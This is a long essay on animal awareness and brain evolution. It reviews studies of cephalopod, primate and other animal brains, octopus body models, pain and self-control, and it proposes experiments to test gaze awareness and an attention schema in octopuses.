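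A first experiment would change where an animal is looking without changing how it moves. Davies and Garcia-Pelegrin (2023) ran a similar experiment with eight dolphins in *Bottlenose dolphins are sensitive to human attentional features, including eye functionality*. A trainer told each dolphin to fetch an object while she was looking, half looking, not looking, or keeping her eyes closed. The dolphins took different amounts of time across these conditions, so the researchers concluded that they are sensitive to whether a person's eyes are open.

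For an octopus, the watcher could be a model predator that always glides along the same path. The model's head and eyes would face the octopus in some trials and face away in others. In a third set of trials, a small screen would hide the model's eyes but not its body. Researchers would time how long the octopus waited before crossing open sand to reach food. Models seem more likely to work as threats than as companions. In *Dynamic Courtship Signals and Mate Preferences in Sepia plangon*, mourning cuttlefish responded to 3D-printed cuttlefish with defensive displays or kept away, and never tried to mate with them.

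If the octopus waited longer when the model faced it, the octopus would be responding to more than movement, but it could still be using a rule that a fish with two visible eyes is dangerous. Gaze following raises the same problem because, as *Cold-blooded culture?* explains, a simple orienting response combined with learning can make an animal look where another is looking. Moving around a barrier to see what the other animal sees is harder, because the observer has to allow for the difference between its own view and the other animal's.

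The best way to rule out such cues is to make the octopus rely on its own experience. Suppose two screens look equally opaque from a distance, but an animal close behind one can see through it. The screens have different frames, and each octopus spends time behind both to learn which one it can see through. It then watches the model predator settle behind one of the screens. It has never met a predator behind either, so it cannot have learned which arrangement is dangerous. If it hides only when the predator is behind the see-through screen, it has probably worked out what the predator can see. The researchers would have to swap the frames between animals in case octopuses disliked one of the frames. Dogs did not use their own experience in a comparable test, so an octopus's failure would not prove much.

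A shark can see an octopus while all its attention is on a fish. To test whether octopuses recognise this, researchers could show an octopus the same film of a predator's head and eye movements every time, but add a small fish. In half the trials the fish would swim where the predator was looking, and in the other half it would swim elsewhere. If the octopus took more risks when the predator's gaze followed the fish, the predator's movements could not explain the difference, since they would be the same in every trial. Researchers would then repeat the test with unfamiliar distractions, in case the octopus had merely learned that predators chasing fish are harmless. They would also need to check that octopuses treat a filmed predator as a real one, since cephalopods see the polarisation of light and many screens alter it.

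An octopus that passed the last test would no longer be a counterexample to the necessity claim, even if it rarely met other octopuses. But it would give little support to the idea that awareness came from living with others, since an animal that hunts and hides alone would also have nonsocial uses for the skill.

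## Whether large brains evolved without social life

Watching octopuses today reveals little about why their ancestors evolved large brains, so biologists compare many species to see whether the more sociable ones have larger brains.

The social brain hypothesis owes much of its influence to one such comparison. Robin Dunbar, a psychologist at Oxford, compared 38 genera of primates and found that those living in larger groups had a larger neocortex, the outer part of a mammal's brain. His explanation was that a monkey has to keep track of its companions' relationships as well as its own. The number of pairs rises from ten in a group of five monkeys to 1,225 in a group of fifty. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) cites estimates of 0.48 to 0.61 for the correlation between group size and relative neocortex size in primates. Group size would then account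 for about a quarter to a third of the variation in relative neocortex size.

Octopuses have large brains for invertebrates, yet most avoid one another. Unless they inherited those brains from sociable ancestors, natural selection must have favored large brains for some reason other than social life.

### How a solitary learner can afford a large brain

Muthukrishna and colleagues developed a mathematical model and a simulation to explain the growth of brains in humans and other animals. They assume that a larger brain is costly, that it can hold more useful knowledge, and that this knowledge helps an animal to survive and breed. In the simulation, an animal with brain size b and knowledge a dies before breeding with probability

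d = (b² / 10,000) × e^(−λa/b)

In the model, an animal's knowledge cannot exceed the size of its brain. Without knowledge, its risk of dying rises with the square of its brain size. Knowledge lowers that risk, and λ (lambda) determines how much protection a given amount provides. An animal with a brain of size 50 and no knowledge has a 25 per cent chance of dying. If it fills that brain with knowledge, the risk falls to about 15 per cent when λ is 0.5, and to about 3 per cent when λ is 2. A high λ can represent a rich habitat, where a little knowledge gives access to a lot of food.

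In the model, knowledgeable animals have more offspring than their neighbours, so a larger brain can spread if the extra young outweigh the extra deaths. This doesn't require social life, because animals can learn by trial and error as well as by copying others, and how much they learn by trial and error depends on their own brains.

In a letter to the journal Inference (2021), members of the same research group proposed cephalopods as a test of this solitary route, which they now call the asocial brain hypothesis. It holds that mostly solitary animals can evolve large brains if their habitat offers enough calories to those that learn for themselves. It predicts larger brains in richer habitats, and a weak, absent or negative relationship between brain size and sociability.

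The prediction about habitat does little to separate the rival accounts, because in the model a rich habitat favours large brains in social learners too. The prediction about sociability is more distinctive, but only a strong positive relationship between brain size and group size would clearly have counted against the hypothesis. The two were correlated even among simulated species that relied mainly on solitary learning, because knowledgeable animals can support larger groups. The correlation was 0.42, compared with 0.72 among social learners. Most of the simulated solitary learners also stayed small-brained, so the model shows that large brains can evolve through solitary learning but does not imply that this is common.

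### Seventy-nine species of cephalopod

Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026) ran the test in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*. They published their predictions before running the analysis. They searched 3,933 papers for information about all 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish with usable measurements of adult brains. They classed a species as solitary if its members avoid one another except to mate, gregarious if they usually or always school, and tolerant if they sometimes gather or put up with neighbours. The main analysis counted tolerant species as solitary.

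A large squid will have a larger brain than a small one whatever its way of life, so the researchers allowed for body size, using the length of the mantle (the sac that holds the organs). They also allowed for ancestry, since two closely related squid may both have inherited large brains from a common ancestor and would then not be independent evidence.

| Comparison | Estimated difference in brain size | 95 per cent interval |
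|---|---|---|
| Seafloor rather than open water | 0.58 | 0.08 to 1.07 |
| Greater minimum depth | −0.17 | −0.28 to −0.04 |
| Deep-sea species | −0.70 | −1.21 to −0.20 |
| Gregarious species | −0.26 | −0.60 to 0.17 |
| Gregarious species, among squid and cuttlefish only | −0.24 | −0.76 to 0.25 |
| Tolerant species, as a separate category | 0.37 | −0.02 to 0.79 |
| More kinds of prey | 0.02 | −0.20 to 0.25 |
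| More kinds of predator | 0.08 | −0.11 to 0.27 |
| More ways of foraging | −0.06 | −0.30 to 0.18 |
| More ways of defending itself | −0.04 | −0.25 to 0.23 |

The table gives differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely the species vary. Basava and colleagues calculated these from the logarithm of each brain volume, so the differences are proportions rather than fixed amounts of tissue. A seafloor species has a brain 0.58 standard deviations larger than an open-water species of the same length. For comparison, a species one standard deviation longer than another has a brain about 0.75 standard deviations larger.

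Given the data and the statistical model, each interval has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value. The interval for seafloor living is entirely above zero, so its link to brain size is probably real, but it could be anywhere from slight to very strong. The interval for gregarious living includes zero. Schooling species may have smaller brains than the others, or brains of about the same size, but they are unlikely to have much larger ones.

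The separate result for squid and cuttlefish matters because the sample contains no gregarious octopuses, so large-brained octopuses might otherwise have produced the whole pattern. Schooling occurs only on the squid and cuttlefish side of the family tree, so living species provide no evidence that octopuses descend from animals that schooled.

The study tests the role of schooling better than the role of social relationships, which schooling does not require. Many supporters of the social brain hypothesis now emphasise the quality of relationships over the number of companions. Basava and colleagues cite evidence that birds in groups of 5 to 30 have larger brains for their size than solitary birds or birds in large flocks, and that the largest-brained whales and dolphins live in mid-sized groups. The positive estimate for tolerant cephalopods might reflect a similar pattern, but it comes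 from only 11 species, which the researchers classed as tolerant for very different reasons. Some gather in the wild, for example, whereas the dwarf cuttlefish merely tolerates company in the laboratory.

The evidence for the asocial brain hypothesis also has a gap. According to the model, large brains are an advantage because they hold knowledge. The researchers therefore predicted that larger-brained species would have more ways of finding food and escaping predators, but they did not find this. They attribute the result to sparse records, which is plausible, since many of these species live where people seldom see them. They had also planned to combine several kinds of behaviour into one score, but dropped the plan because the measures had too little in common. In the London School of Economics announcement, *New research finds ecological factors, not social behaviour, explain brain size*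 (2026), Muthukrishna, who led the project, concluded that "there's more than one path to evolving intelligence". However, the study measured brains and failed to connect them with flexible behaviour.

The measurements cover only about a tenth of living cephalopod species, and for most species they come from a single animal. They include the optic lobes but not the nerve cords in the arms, where most of an octopus's neurons are.

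Even a firm link between living on the seafloor and having a large brain would not show which came first. A complicated habitat may have favoured larger brains, or larger-brained animals may have been better able to colonise it. A third trait may also have evolved along with both. Basava and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish these possibilities. They treat the seafloor as a rich and complex habitat, but their more direct measures of complexity, the number of types of prey and the number of types of predator, showed no clear relationship with brain size. The prey and predator records are also incomplete.

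In an earlier study, *Cerebrotypes in Cephalopods*, Ponte, Taite and colleagues (2021) also linked cephalopod brains to habitat, but they compared the brains' composition. They sorted 52 species into ten clusters by the relative sizes of different brain regions, and the clusters partly matched the animals' ways of life. The researchers could check the effect of ancestry in fewer than 30 species, and they present their conclusions as preliminary.

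### Diet and company in primates

The primate evidence has become more complicated since Dunbar's comparison. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) lists 17 earlier studies with conflicting results on how much group size, diet and other factors matter for brain size. One of the larger studies, covering 144 species, found an effect of diet but not of social life.

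Grabowski and colleagues suspected that earlier results disagreed partly because most studies assume that a species' brain adapts at once to a new way of life. In their own analysis of 128 species, they allowed for a delay, so that a monkey whose ancestors only recently took to eating leaves might still have a brain of the size typical of fruit-eaters. Diet, mating system and group size together explained 31 per cent of the differences in brain size that body size did not account for.

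Leaf-eating primates tended to have smaller brains, perhaps because a gut that can digest leaves uses energy that a larger brain would need. Brain size was also associated with mating system. In some primates, each male's range overlaps those of several females that live apart. In others, males and females live together and both have several mates. Among species that do not specialise in leaves, the model predicts that the second system would produce brains three times as large as the first over the 73 million years of primate evolution. However, species that live in larger groups had slightly smaller brains, an effect that seems to come entirely from lemurs and their close relatives. The study therefore supports a role for social life but undermines the use of group size to measure it, as the hypothesis originally did.

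In *Why big brains?*, Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021) reached a similar conclusion about whole brains. Across 83 primate species, those that ate more kinds of food and those that lived in larger groups had larger brains, but ecological measures predicted brain size better than social ones. The best combination of predictors for neocortex size was diet, home range size, lifespan and age at weaning. The absence of any social measure is a difficulty for the social brain hypothesis, which was originally based on the neocortex.

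Shultz and Dunbar (2022), who support the social brain hypothesis, reviewed 44 published analyses in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*. They report that social behaviour is consistently associated with absolute brain size and with the neocortex, whereas diet is associated with brain size relative to the body. If they are right, studies that use relative brain size will tend to find an association with diet but not with social behaviour. Basava and colleagues in effect measured relative brain size, because they compared cephalopods of the same length. It is unknown whether this primate pattern extends to cephalopods, which have no neocortex.

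### Carnivores, mole-rats and reptiles

The social brain hypothesis has less support in some other animals. Chambers and colleagues found none among 85 species of carnivore. Neither social nor ecological measures predicted whole-brain size well, and the clearest link was that species with fewer young each year had larger brains. Carnivores with larger home ranges had a larger cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement and may also help animals remember places. Bears and the group that includes weasels and raccoons are mostly much less sociable than the dog family, but their relative brain size increased similarly as they evolved. Consistent with this, a fossil study cited by Basava and colleagues concluded that dogs and their relatives probably account for the apparent link between sociability and brain growth in carnivores.

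African mole-rats offer a cleaner comparison because they differ greatly in social life but little in other ways. All live underground and eat the buried parts of plants. Some are solitary and attack intruders of their own species, while others live in lasting families, often with only one breeding pair. Kverková, Bělíková and colleagues (2018), in *Sociality does not drive the evolution of large brains in eusocial African mole-rats*, counted neurons in 11 species. The solitary species had more neurons in the forebrain than the social ones, and the number in the cortex fell as group size rose.

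This result counts against the idea that group living as such requires a larger brain. It does not show that living alone makes a mole-rat cleverer, because solitary species also have larger bodies, and solitary and social species did not differ in brain size relative to the body or in the number of neurons for a brain of a given size. Kverková and colleagues suggest that competition within the group may be what matters. Most members of a mole-rat family are non-breeding helpers, and they gain little by outwitting the relatives they help to raise.

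Among reptiles other than birds, solitary species have larger brains for their size than social ones, according to a study that Basava and colleagues cite. The study also found no link between brain size and habitat complexity, so it supports neither the social brain hypothesis nor the ecological alternative.

### Wasps that hunted before they had colonies

Comparisons of living species rarely reveal whether social life or a larger brain came first, but wasps, bees and ants are an exception. As *An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects* explains, early observers thought that social species had larger mushroom bodies, a pair of brain structures important for learning and memory. Sarah Farris and Susanne Schulmeister challenged this in 2011 by comparing 22 species from across the group.

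Plant-eating species on the oldest branches of the family tree have small, simple mushroom bodies with no input from the eyes. Large mushroom bodies with visual input appeared about 90 million years before the group's first colonies, when some wasps became parasitoids, which lay their eggs in or on other insects that their young then eat. Social wasps and honeybees therefore inherited enlarged mushroom bodies from solitary ancestors. The enlargement may have evolved because female parasitoids have to search for hosts, but the order of events alone cannot prove this.

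Colonies may later have reduced the need for individual brainpower. Drexel University's *Do Insect Societies Share Brain Power?* reports that Sean O'Donnell and his colleagues compared social and solitary wasps and concluded that the brain regions for central processing shrank as social behaviour evolved. O'Donnell suggests that members of a colony can rely on one another and so invest less in their own brains. Not all insects follow this pattern. *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants* calls the evidence equivocal, citing ants in which species with larger colonies have workers with relatively larger brains, and bees in which social life is associated with larger brains.

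These findings weaken the social brain hypothesis as a general law, but insect colonies differ from monkey troops. Sterile workers do not compete to breed, so they have less need than monkeys to form alliances or deceive rivals.

### Evidence that company matters

Some researchers have compared sociability with performance in tests of learning and problem-solving, rather than with brain size. Basava and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of many studies, that found a positive relationship between sociality and cognition. The relationship held between species, within species and during individual development, and was no weaker in other animals than in primates. *Does the Post‐Natal Social Environment Influence Cognitive Development in a Social Gecko?* describes this as general support for the social hypothesis, but warns that most of the research concerns mammals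 and birds. Insects were the only invertebrates in the meta-analysis, so it does not show whether the relationship extends to cephalopods.

Comparisons within one species avoid many of the differences that complicate comparisons between species. In *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis*, Ashton, Thornton and Ridley (2018) report that Australian magpies from larger groups do better in cognitive tests.

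In *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes*, Ma, Bose and colleagues (2025) compared two wild populations of a small cichlid that shelters in empty shells in Lake Tanganyika. At one site the shells lie close together, and a fish had about six neighbours within 50 centimetres. At the other site the shells are usually more than ten metres apart, and a fish typically had only its mate nearby. Fish at the crowded site interacted about seven times as often, but the two populations fed at similar rates.

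At average body weight, fish from the crowded site had brains about 17 per cent larger than those from the sparse site. The telencephalon, a forebrain region involved in social decisions, was also larger relative to the rest of the brain. This is good evidence that brain size can vary with social setting when diet is much the same. But with only one population of each kind, any other difference between the sites could have contributed. Fish brains also change readily with experience, so the crowded fish may have grown larger brains during their lives without any genetic change. They formed no stable groups, whereas most of the fish filmed at the sparse site belonged to breeding pairs. If social contact enlarged the crowded fish's brains, frequent encounters seem to have mattered more than lasting bonds.

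Social life may also improve particular skills without making an animal better at everything. MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013), in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, tested 96 primates from six species on one social and one nonsocial task. Species that live in larger groups did better only on the social task. The expansion claim would predict this pattern, because social skills could grow out of abilities that solitary animals already have. A comparison of whole brains might not reveal it.

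### From brain size to awareness

Inferring awareness from a large brain takes two further inferences, and neither is secure. The first is that an animal with a larger brain has more complex cognition. Logan, Avin and colleagues, in *Beyond Brain Size*, argue that brain size and cognition are connected much less directly than comparative studies tend to assume. In one experiment they discuss, researchers bred guppies for larger or smaller brains until the two lines differed by about 15 per cent in relative brain size. The large-brained fish did better in some learning tests, but almost all the differences in behaviour depended on the fish's sex or on the test.

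Small changes in brain circuits can also alter learning without changing the brain's size. When researchers gave mice the human version of FOXP2, a gene involved in language, the mice improved at certain learning tasks although their brains stayed much the same size. A species might likewise acquire a new way of solving problems without a detectable change in brain volume. Brain size may still be a rough guide to ability in some groups, but each group needs its own evidence. In cephalopods, Basava and colleagues did not find the expected link between brain size and behaviour.

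The second inference is that a more intelligent animal is more aware, or feels more. None of the main theories of awareness implies that this follows from brain size. Graziano's attention schema is a deliberately crude model, so it might occupy only a small part of a brain, and an animal could have a large brain without one. Merker locates felt experience in the brainstem, and Humphrey thinks octopuses lack it despite their intelligence.

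The cephalopod results therefore challenge a social theory of awareness only if the theory relies on brain size. Someone might argue that awareness requires a large brain and that only social life could have led one to evolve. Octopuses make the second premise hard to defend. But neither the necessity claim nor the origin claim depends on this argument, so a theorist who holds either can accept that octopuses evolved large brains without social life and still deny that they are aware.

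## Evidence of self-models and feeling in octopuses and cuttlefish

Brain size is a poor guide to awareness, so the case for aware octopuses has to rest on experiments with the animals. Some test whether an octopus has a model of its own body, and others test whether injury makes it feel bad. Nobody seems to have tested whether an octopus or a cuttlefish models its own attention, which is what awareness depends on in Graziano's theory.

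### A fake arm

Psychologists use the rubber hand illusion to study how people model their own bodies. The experimenter hides one of a person's hands, puts a rubber hand in view, and touches both at the same time. Most people soon feel that the rubber hand is part of their body, and they show signs of alarm if somebody threatens it. Macaques respond similarly, and so do mice with a rubber tail.

Kawashima and Ikeda (2025), in *Rubber arm illusion in octopus*, adapted the rubber hand illusion procedure for plain-body octopuses. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Octopuses Fall for the Rubber Hand Illusion, Just Like Humans*, they covered one of each octopus's arms with an opaque partition with a soft gel arm attached. They stroked both arms at the same time with plastic calipers for about eight seconds, then stopped touching the real arm and pinched the fake one with steel tweezers. All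 six octopuses reacted defensively.

Cadete and Longo (2025) report in *Body ownership*, a commentary on the experiment, that the octopuses pulled back the real arm in 79 per cent of trials, changed posture in 56 per cent, changed colour in 47 per cent and fled in 25 per cent. There were three control conditions: the strokes on the two arms were out of time with each other, the researchers stroked neither arm before the pinch, or the real arm lay curved behind the partition while the fake arm was straight. In each, the octopuses pulled back the arm in at most 10 per cent of trials, and the other reactions were almost absent.

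Seeing tweezers close on an arm was therefore not enough to alarm the octopuses. The curved-arm condition is the most informative of the three because the octopus could not see its real arm. Its nervous system must have held information about that arm's posture and compared it with what the octopus saw. That meets the definition of a self-model, although the sample was small. Scientific American's *Freaky ‘Rubber Hand’ Illusion Works on Octopuses, Too* reports that the six were those "that met the researchers' test conditions", so the result may not hold for every octopus.

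The finding is surprising because the octopus brain lacks the orderly body map of the mammalian cortex, and the arms rely mostly on touch and taste rather than sight. Cadete and Longo infer that octopuses and mammals evolved this sense of the body separately, since their last common ancestor was a wormlike animal. An octopus needs to know where its arms are whether or not it ever meets another octopus, so a body model in this lineage needs no social explanation.

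It is harder to tell whether the octopus *feels* that the fake arm belongs to it, because the best evidence of this feeling in people is what they report, and octopuses can't report theirs. Cadete and Longo consider the possibility that octopuses have a sophisticated system for organising defence but no experience of owning a body. They lean towards thinking that octopuses do have this experience, because the response depended on sight, touch and posture together and involved several bodily systems. These findings make a simple reflex unlikely, but a single alarm signal in the brain could change an animal's colour, posture and arm position all at once without any feeling, so the variety of responses is weaker evidence of feeling than it first seems.

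Kristin Andrews told Scientific American that the study seems to offer evidence that octopuses are "self-conscious" in the sense of being aware of their bodies. She warned against assuming that they share the human belief in a core self separate from the body.

A body model also differs from an attention schema, which would have to represent the animal's attention. A body model describes where an arm is and which touches belong to it, and this description would be the same whether the octopus was attending to the arm or to a passing crab. An animal could have an excellent model of its arms while simple competition among signals determined what it attended to.

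### Injury and relief

A severed octopus arm will pull away from a pinch or acid, so withdrawal alone is not evidence of pain. It shows only nociception, the nervous system's detection of damage or possible damage. To find evidence of pain, researchers look for a lasting unpleasant state that changes the whole animal's behavior.

In an experiment published in 2021, the biologist Robyn Crook tested for such a state in Bock's pygmy octopus, whose body is about 14 millimetres long. Each group had seven or eight animals. The tank had a small start box between two larger chambers, one with spotted walls and the other with striped ones.

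1. On the first day, the octopus explored for 15 minutes, and Crook recorded which chamber it preferred.
2. On the second day, she lightly sedated the octopus and injected one arm with either dilute acetic acid or salt water. About 15 minutes after it recovered, she confined it in its preferred chamber for 20 minutes. Each animal also spent 20 minutes in the other chamber after a salt-water injection.
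3. Five to six hours later, the octopus could again choose where to go.

Octopuses injected with acid avoided the chamber they had originally preferred, while those injected with only salt water did not change their preference. The acid group had been sedated during the injection and had recovered before entering the chamber, so they could not have associated the chamber with the needle. They seem to have associated it with a state that continued while they were inside.

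In a second version, octopuses spent time in their preferred chamber after an acid injection. Crook then injected the same site with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and moved them to the chamber they had liked less, which they later came to prefer. Octopuses that had received salt water instead of acid did not come to prefer the lidocaine chamber, so lidocaine was not attractive in itself.

Crook interpreted this as a search for relief. Scientific American's *Octopus ‘Teachers’ Demonstrate They Feel Emotional Pain* quotes her as saying that "a lot of conscious processing" has to happen for an octopus to compare the two states and choose. In their review of sentience, Schnell and colleagues point out that the experiment lacked a necessary control group, which would have received an injection of acid and then one of salt water instead of lidocaine before going into the less preferred chamber.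 Without this group, the experiment can't rule out that the octopuses may have been avoiding the acid chamber and went to the only other large one. The experiment gives good evidence that octopuses avoid a place where they were hurting, or at least where their nerves were signalling damage, but weaker evidence that they value relief.

Other results make it likely that the brain is involved. Crook found that the nerves connecting the arms to the brain kept firing for more than 30 minutes after an acid injection, until lidocaine silenced them. *Designing Brains for Pain* describes an older experiment in which blinded octopuses learned by touch to reject an object associated with a mild electric shock. Octopuses without the upper part of the brain kept accepting the object despite the shocks. They may have stopped feeling pain, or they may just have been unable to learn, because that part of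 the brain contains the vertical lobe, which is important for memory.

How an octopus treats a wound also suggests that it represents where the wound is. Schnell and colleagues describe algae octopuses that held a crushed arm in their beaks for at least ten minutes. Six hours later, three of the five injured animals were wrapping neighbouring arms around the damaged one. In Crook's experiment, octopuses groomed the acid injection site with their beaks throughout their 20 minutes of confinement and stripped off a small piece of skin. Octopuses do not strip skin after a pinch or a cut, so they may distinguish chemical from mechanical injury. Stripping the skin might help release venom after a sting.

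Cuttlefish show similar behaviour. *Impact of Lidocaine on Pain-Related Grooming in Cuttlefish* (Kuo et al., 2022) found that young pharaoh cuttlefish brush their arms over the spot where they were given acid, and do so less after lidocaine. Injured squid instead become more sensitive to touch over the whole body and do not tend the wound, even when they can reach it. A squid might still feel pain, but its behaviour gives no sign that it knows where the pain is.

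These findings could also be explained without feeling. A nervous system could mark a place as bad whenever damage signals arrive there, and direct grooming to the source of the signals. Lidocaine acts on the nerves in the arm, so it would stop these signals whether or not the octopus felt them. A drug that acted only on the brain's response to damage would be a better test.

*Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2026) sets a demanding standard for such evidence. It does not accept a function as sufficient evidence of feeling in an animal if an artificial system could carry out the same function with no independent evidence that the system felt anything. By this standard, avoiding a place associated with damage would not be sufficient evidence of feeling in a rat or an octopus. Schnell and colleagues instead argue for consistency. Scientists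 already accept markers of this kind as raising the probability that rats feel pain, so they should accept the same markers in an octopus. This is a good argument against treating the two animals differently, but it cannot persuade someone who doubts the markers in both.

A better marker might be how an animal weighs pain against reward. For example, an octopus might put up with more stings from the anemone on a hermit crab's shell if the crab were larger. Octopuses do stop attacking such crabs after repeated stings, but nobody has tested whether they would persist for a better meal. In another experiment, hungry cuttlefish fled only from a stronger simulated predator, though this happened at just one of the two vibration frequencies tested. They may have judged food to be worth the risk, or hunger may have made them slower to notice the threat. Schnell and colleagues found no properly controlled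 test of such trade-offs in any cephalopod.

In their 2026 review, Schnell and colleagues assess cephalopods against eight criteria that concern felt experience, especially pain, and not awareness. They conclude with high or very high confidence that octopuses and cuttlefish each meet six, although an earlier manuscript credited octopuses with seven. Squid meet five and nautiluses only one. Where an animal did not meet a criterion, evidence was lacking; the animal had not clearly failed it.

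### Waiting and remembering

Cuttlefish can put off eating to get better food. Alexandra Schnell describes her 2021 experiment in The Conversation's *Clever cuttlefish show advanced self-control, like chimps and crows*. Each cuttlefish faced two transparent chambers. One held a piece of king prawn that the cuttlefish could eat at once. The other held a live grass shrimp, which it preferred but could reach only after a delay, and only if it left the prawn alone. The delays began at ten seconds and rose in ten-second steps. All six animals waited for the shrimp, for up to 130 seconds. The University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub-standard snacks* adds that two more cuttlefish refused to take part.

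The cuttlefish might merely have learned to hold back whenever they saw two chambers. To check this, Schnell's team paired the prawn with a shrimp that never became available, as Hakai Magazine's *Clever Cuttlefish Have Passed the Marshmallow Test* describes. The cuttlefish did not wait for the shrimp, so their restraint evidently depended on what they could expect to get.

Biologists often explain self-control in apes and crows by their long lives and social bonds, since an animal that resists temptation can help a partner and receive help later. Schnell argues that this cannot explain self-control in cuttlefish, which are short-lived and not social. Cuttlefish hide motionless for long periods and risk being seen whenever they feed, so she suggests that waiting for better prey lets them feed more efficiently and spend less time exposed. "Not social" is a little strong for cuttlefish in general,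 given the courtship tricks of the mourning cuttlefish, but they have no lasting partners who could return their help.

The cuttlefish that waited longest also did best on a learning test. Each animal learned which of two coloured markers signalled food, then had to switch when the researchers reversed the rule. The study tested only six cuttlefish, so this relationship is tentative.

Waiting shows control over action, and perhaps over attention. A cuttlefish might wait by keeping its attention off the prawn, or it might attend to the prawn throughout and suppress the urge to strike. The experiment was not designed to distinguish between these possibilities.

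Cuttlefish can also remember what they ate, where they ate it and how long ago. Christelle Jozet-Alves and colleagues reported this in 2013, and Schnell's team found the same in 2021 in 24 cuttlefish, half of them close to the end of their lives. Pieces of prawn became available again at one place after an hour, and live shrimp at another after three hours. The cuttlefish learned to go to the prawn after a short delay and to the shrimp after a long one. The places changed from day to day, so the animals could not rely on always going to the same spot.

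Psychologists call this episodic-like memory. People usually have a sense of reliving an episode when they remember it, but a cuttlefish could use a record of food, place and time without that experience. In 2020, Pauline Billard and colleagues came closer to testing self-knowledge when they found that cuttlefish could indicate whether they had seen or smelled something three hours earlier. This could mean that a cuttlefish represents itself as having seen a shrimp. A simpler explanation is that stored sights and smells differ in ways the animal can learn to distinguish.

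There seems to be no published test of whether a cephalopod knows how sure it is. Researchers have tested this in other animals by letting them decline a difficult question, or by measuring how long they will wait for a reward after answering. Rats wait longer when they are more likely to have been right. The second method should suit cuttlefish, since they are willing to wait. A cuttlefish could choose between two similar markers, then wait by its choice for an unpredictable time to receive a shrimp. If it gave up sooner after wrong choices than after right ones of equal difficulty, it would be tracking something about the quality of its own decision.

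Direct studies of selective attention in cephalopods are also scarce. A hunting octopus responds to some things and ignores others, but few experiments have measured what draws its attention, how long it stays focused or whether it can shift its attention at will.

### One octopus or several

All these experiments treat the octopus as one subject, but its anatomy makes that questionable. Bundles of nerve cells in the arms condense the signals from the suckers and skin before passing them to the brain, so much of what an arm senses may never reach the brain.

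Carls-Diamante argues in *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* that if octopuses are conscious, both the whole animal and an individual arm might have experiences of their own. Her case rests on how much an arm can do without detailed instructions from the brain. She presents the idea as a possibility to investigate, since nobody knows how much nervous tissue an experience requires or how closely connected the tissue has to be.

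The same anatomy fits at least two other interpretations. The octopus may be a single subject that experiences whatever its arms sense, or one that doesn't notice much of what they do, just as people walk without following the action of each muscle.

The psychologist Jennifer Mather argues that the octopus is a unified animal whose brain chooses what to do while its arms manage the details. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* (Mather, 2022) describes pain as a sensation that becomes an experience through central monitoring, evaluation and decision-making, which implies that an arm recoiling from acid feels nothing on its own.

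Experiments support Mather's claim that the parts work together. *Do octopuses' arms have a mind of their own?*, a news release from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, describes a maze that an octopus explored with one arm. The octopus couldn't see the arm or the food, but it learned which side to choose. Tamar Gutnick and her colleagues concluded that the brain did the learning, using information from the arm. Kawashima and Ikeda (2025), in *Cross-modal object recognition and reliability between visual and tactile senses in octopus*, found that octopuses can recognise objects across sight and touch, so they can connect what their arms feel with what their eyes see.

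The fake-arm experiment provides further evidence because the animal moved its real arm when it saw tweezers pinch the fake one. The tweezers never touched the real arm, so a local reflex could not have caused the movement. An injured octopus likewise uses its beak and healthy arms to protect the damaged one, and the whole animal later avoids the place where the arm hurt.

This evidence counts strongly against the idea that the eight arms act independently. It does not rule out Carls-Diamante's proposal, because an arm could have a simple experience of its own and still send signals to the brain. But the case for experience in a severed arm is much weaker than the case for experience in a whole octopus. A severed arm has nociceptors, the nerve endings that respond to damage, and it pulls away from harm. However, none of the studies that Schnell and colleagues discuss shows a severed arm learning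 to avoid a place or tending a wound. Anyone who attributes feeling to octopuses mainly because of those abilities has little reason to attribute it to their arms.

The arms also affect how to test Graziano's theory. If each arm selects signals for itself, an octopus has local forms of attention as well as any attention its brain controls, and a schema in the brain might represent only the brain-controlled kind. A test for an attention schema should therefore use vision, which depends on the brain, and measure where the octopus turns its eyes and body before its arms start to explore.

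### A test for an attention schema

McCormick's participants steered their attention away only from cues they saw. If his task were repeated with an octopus and progressively fainter flashes, any change in its behaviour could arise because fainter flashes carry less information. A better experiment would use two kinds of flash that attract the octopus's attention equally, but one of which it detects more reliably.

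An octopus would look out from its den at a left and a right panel. A flash would appear on one panel, and a moment later a target would appear on the same panel or the other one. The octopus would get food for reaching the target. Lamps behind the panels would avoid the polarisation problem that video screens cause.

The researchers would first measure how strongly each flash attracts attention, using flashes that give no clue to where the target will appear. If the octopus turned faster to targets on the side of the flash, the difference in speed would measure the attraction. Some flashes would be dim. Others would be brighter, but a ring of light would follow almost at once to hide them, as in Graziano and Webb's experiment. The researchers would adjust both kinds until they attracted attention equally.

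Next, the octopus would learn to touch a ball if there had been a flash and a cube if there had not. Its choice would stand in for a person's report. The experiment could continue only if the octopus usually chose the ball after a dim flash and the cube after a flash with a ring, even though both kinds of flash had drawn its attention.

The researchers would then change the rule so that the target usually appeared opposite the flash. The octopus would practise with bright flashes until it reliably turned the other way. Finally, the researchers would mix in the two matched kinds of flash. If octopuses resemble people, they should turn away from a dim flash but still be drawn to a flash with a ring.

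Even then, the octopus might simply have learned the rule "flash on the left, turn right", and a flash with a ring might fail to trigger it. A model also works in situations the animal has not practised, so a last stage would test the octopus in one. The octopus would expect food on the right, and a gentle jet of water, new to it in this task, would draw its attention to the left. The jet's strength would vary between trials. An octopus that kept track of its own attention should correct more when the jet had drawn its attention further away, and should do so from the first few trials.

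| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| It turns away from both kinds of matched flash | It controls attention equally well whether or not it can indicate that it detected the flash, unlike people |
| It turns away from neither | It has not learned to control attention with weak signals, or the task is too hard |
| It turns away only from dim flashes, and does not correct for the jet | It has learned a rule about flashes |
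| It turns away only from dim flashes, and corrects for jets of different strengths | It probably uses a model of its own attention |

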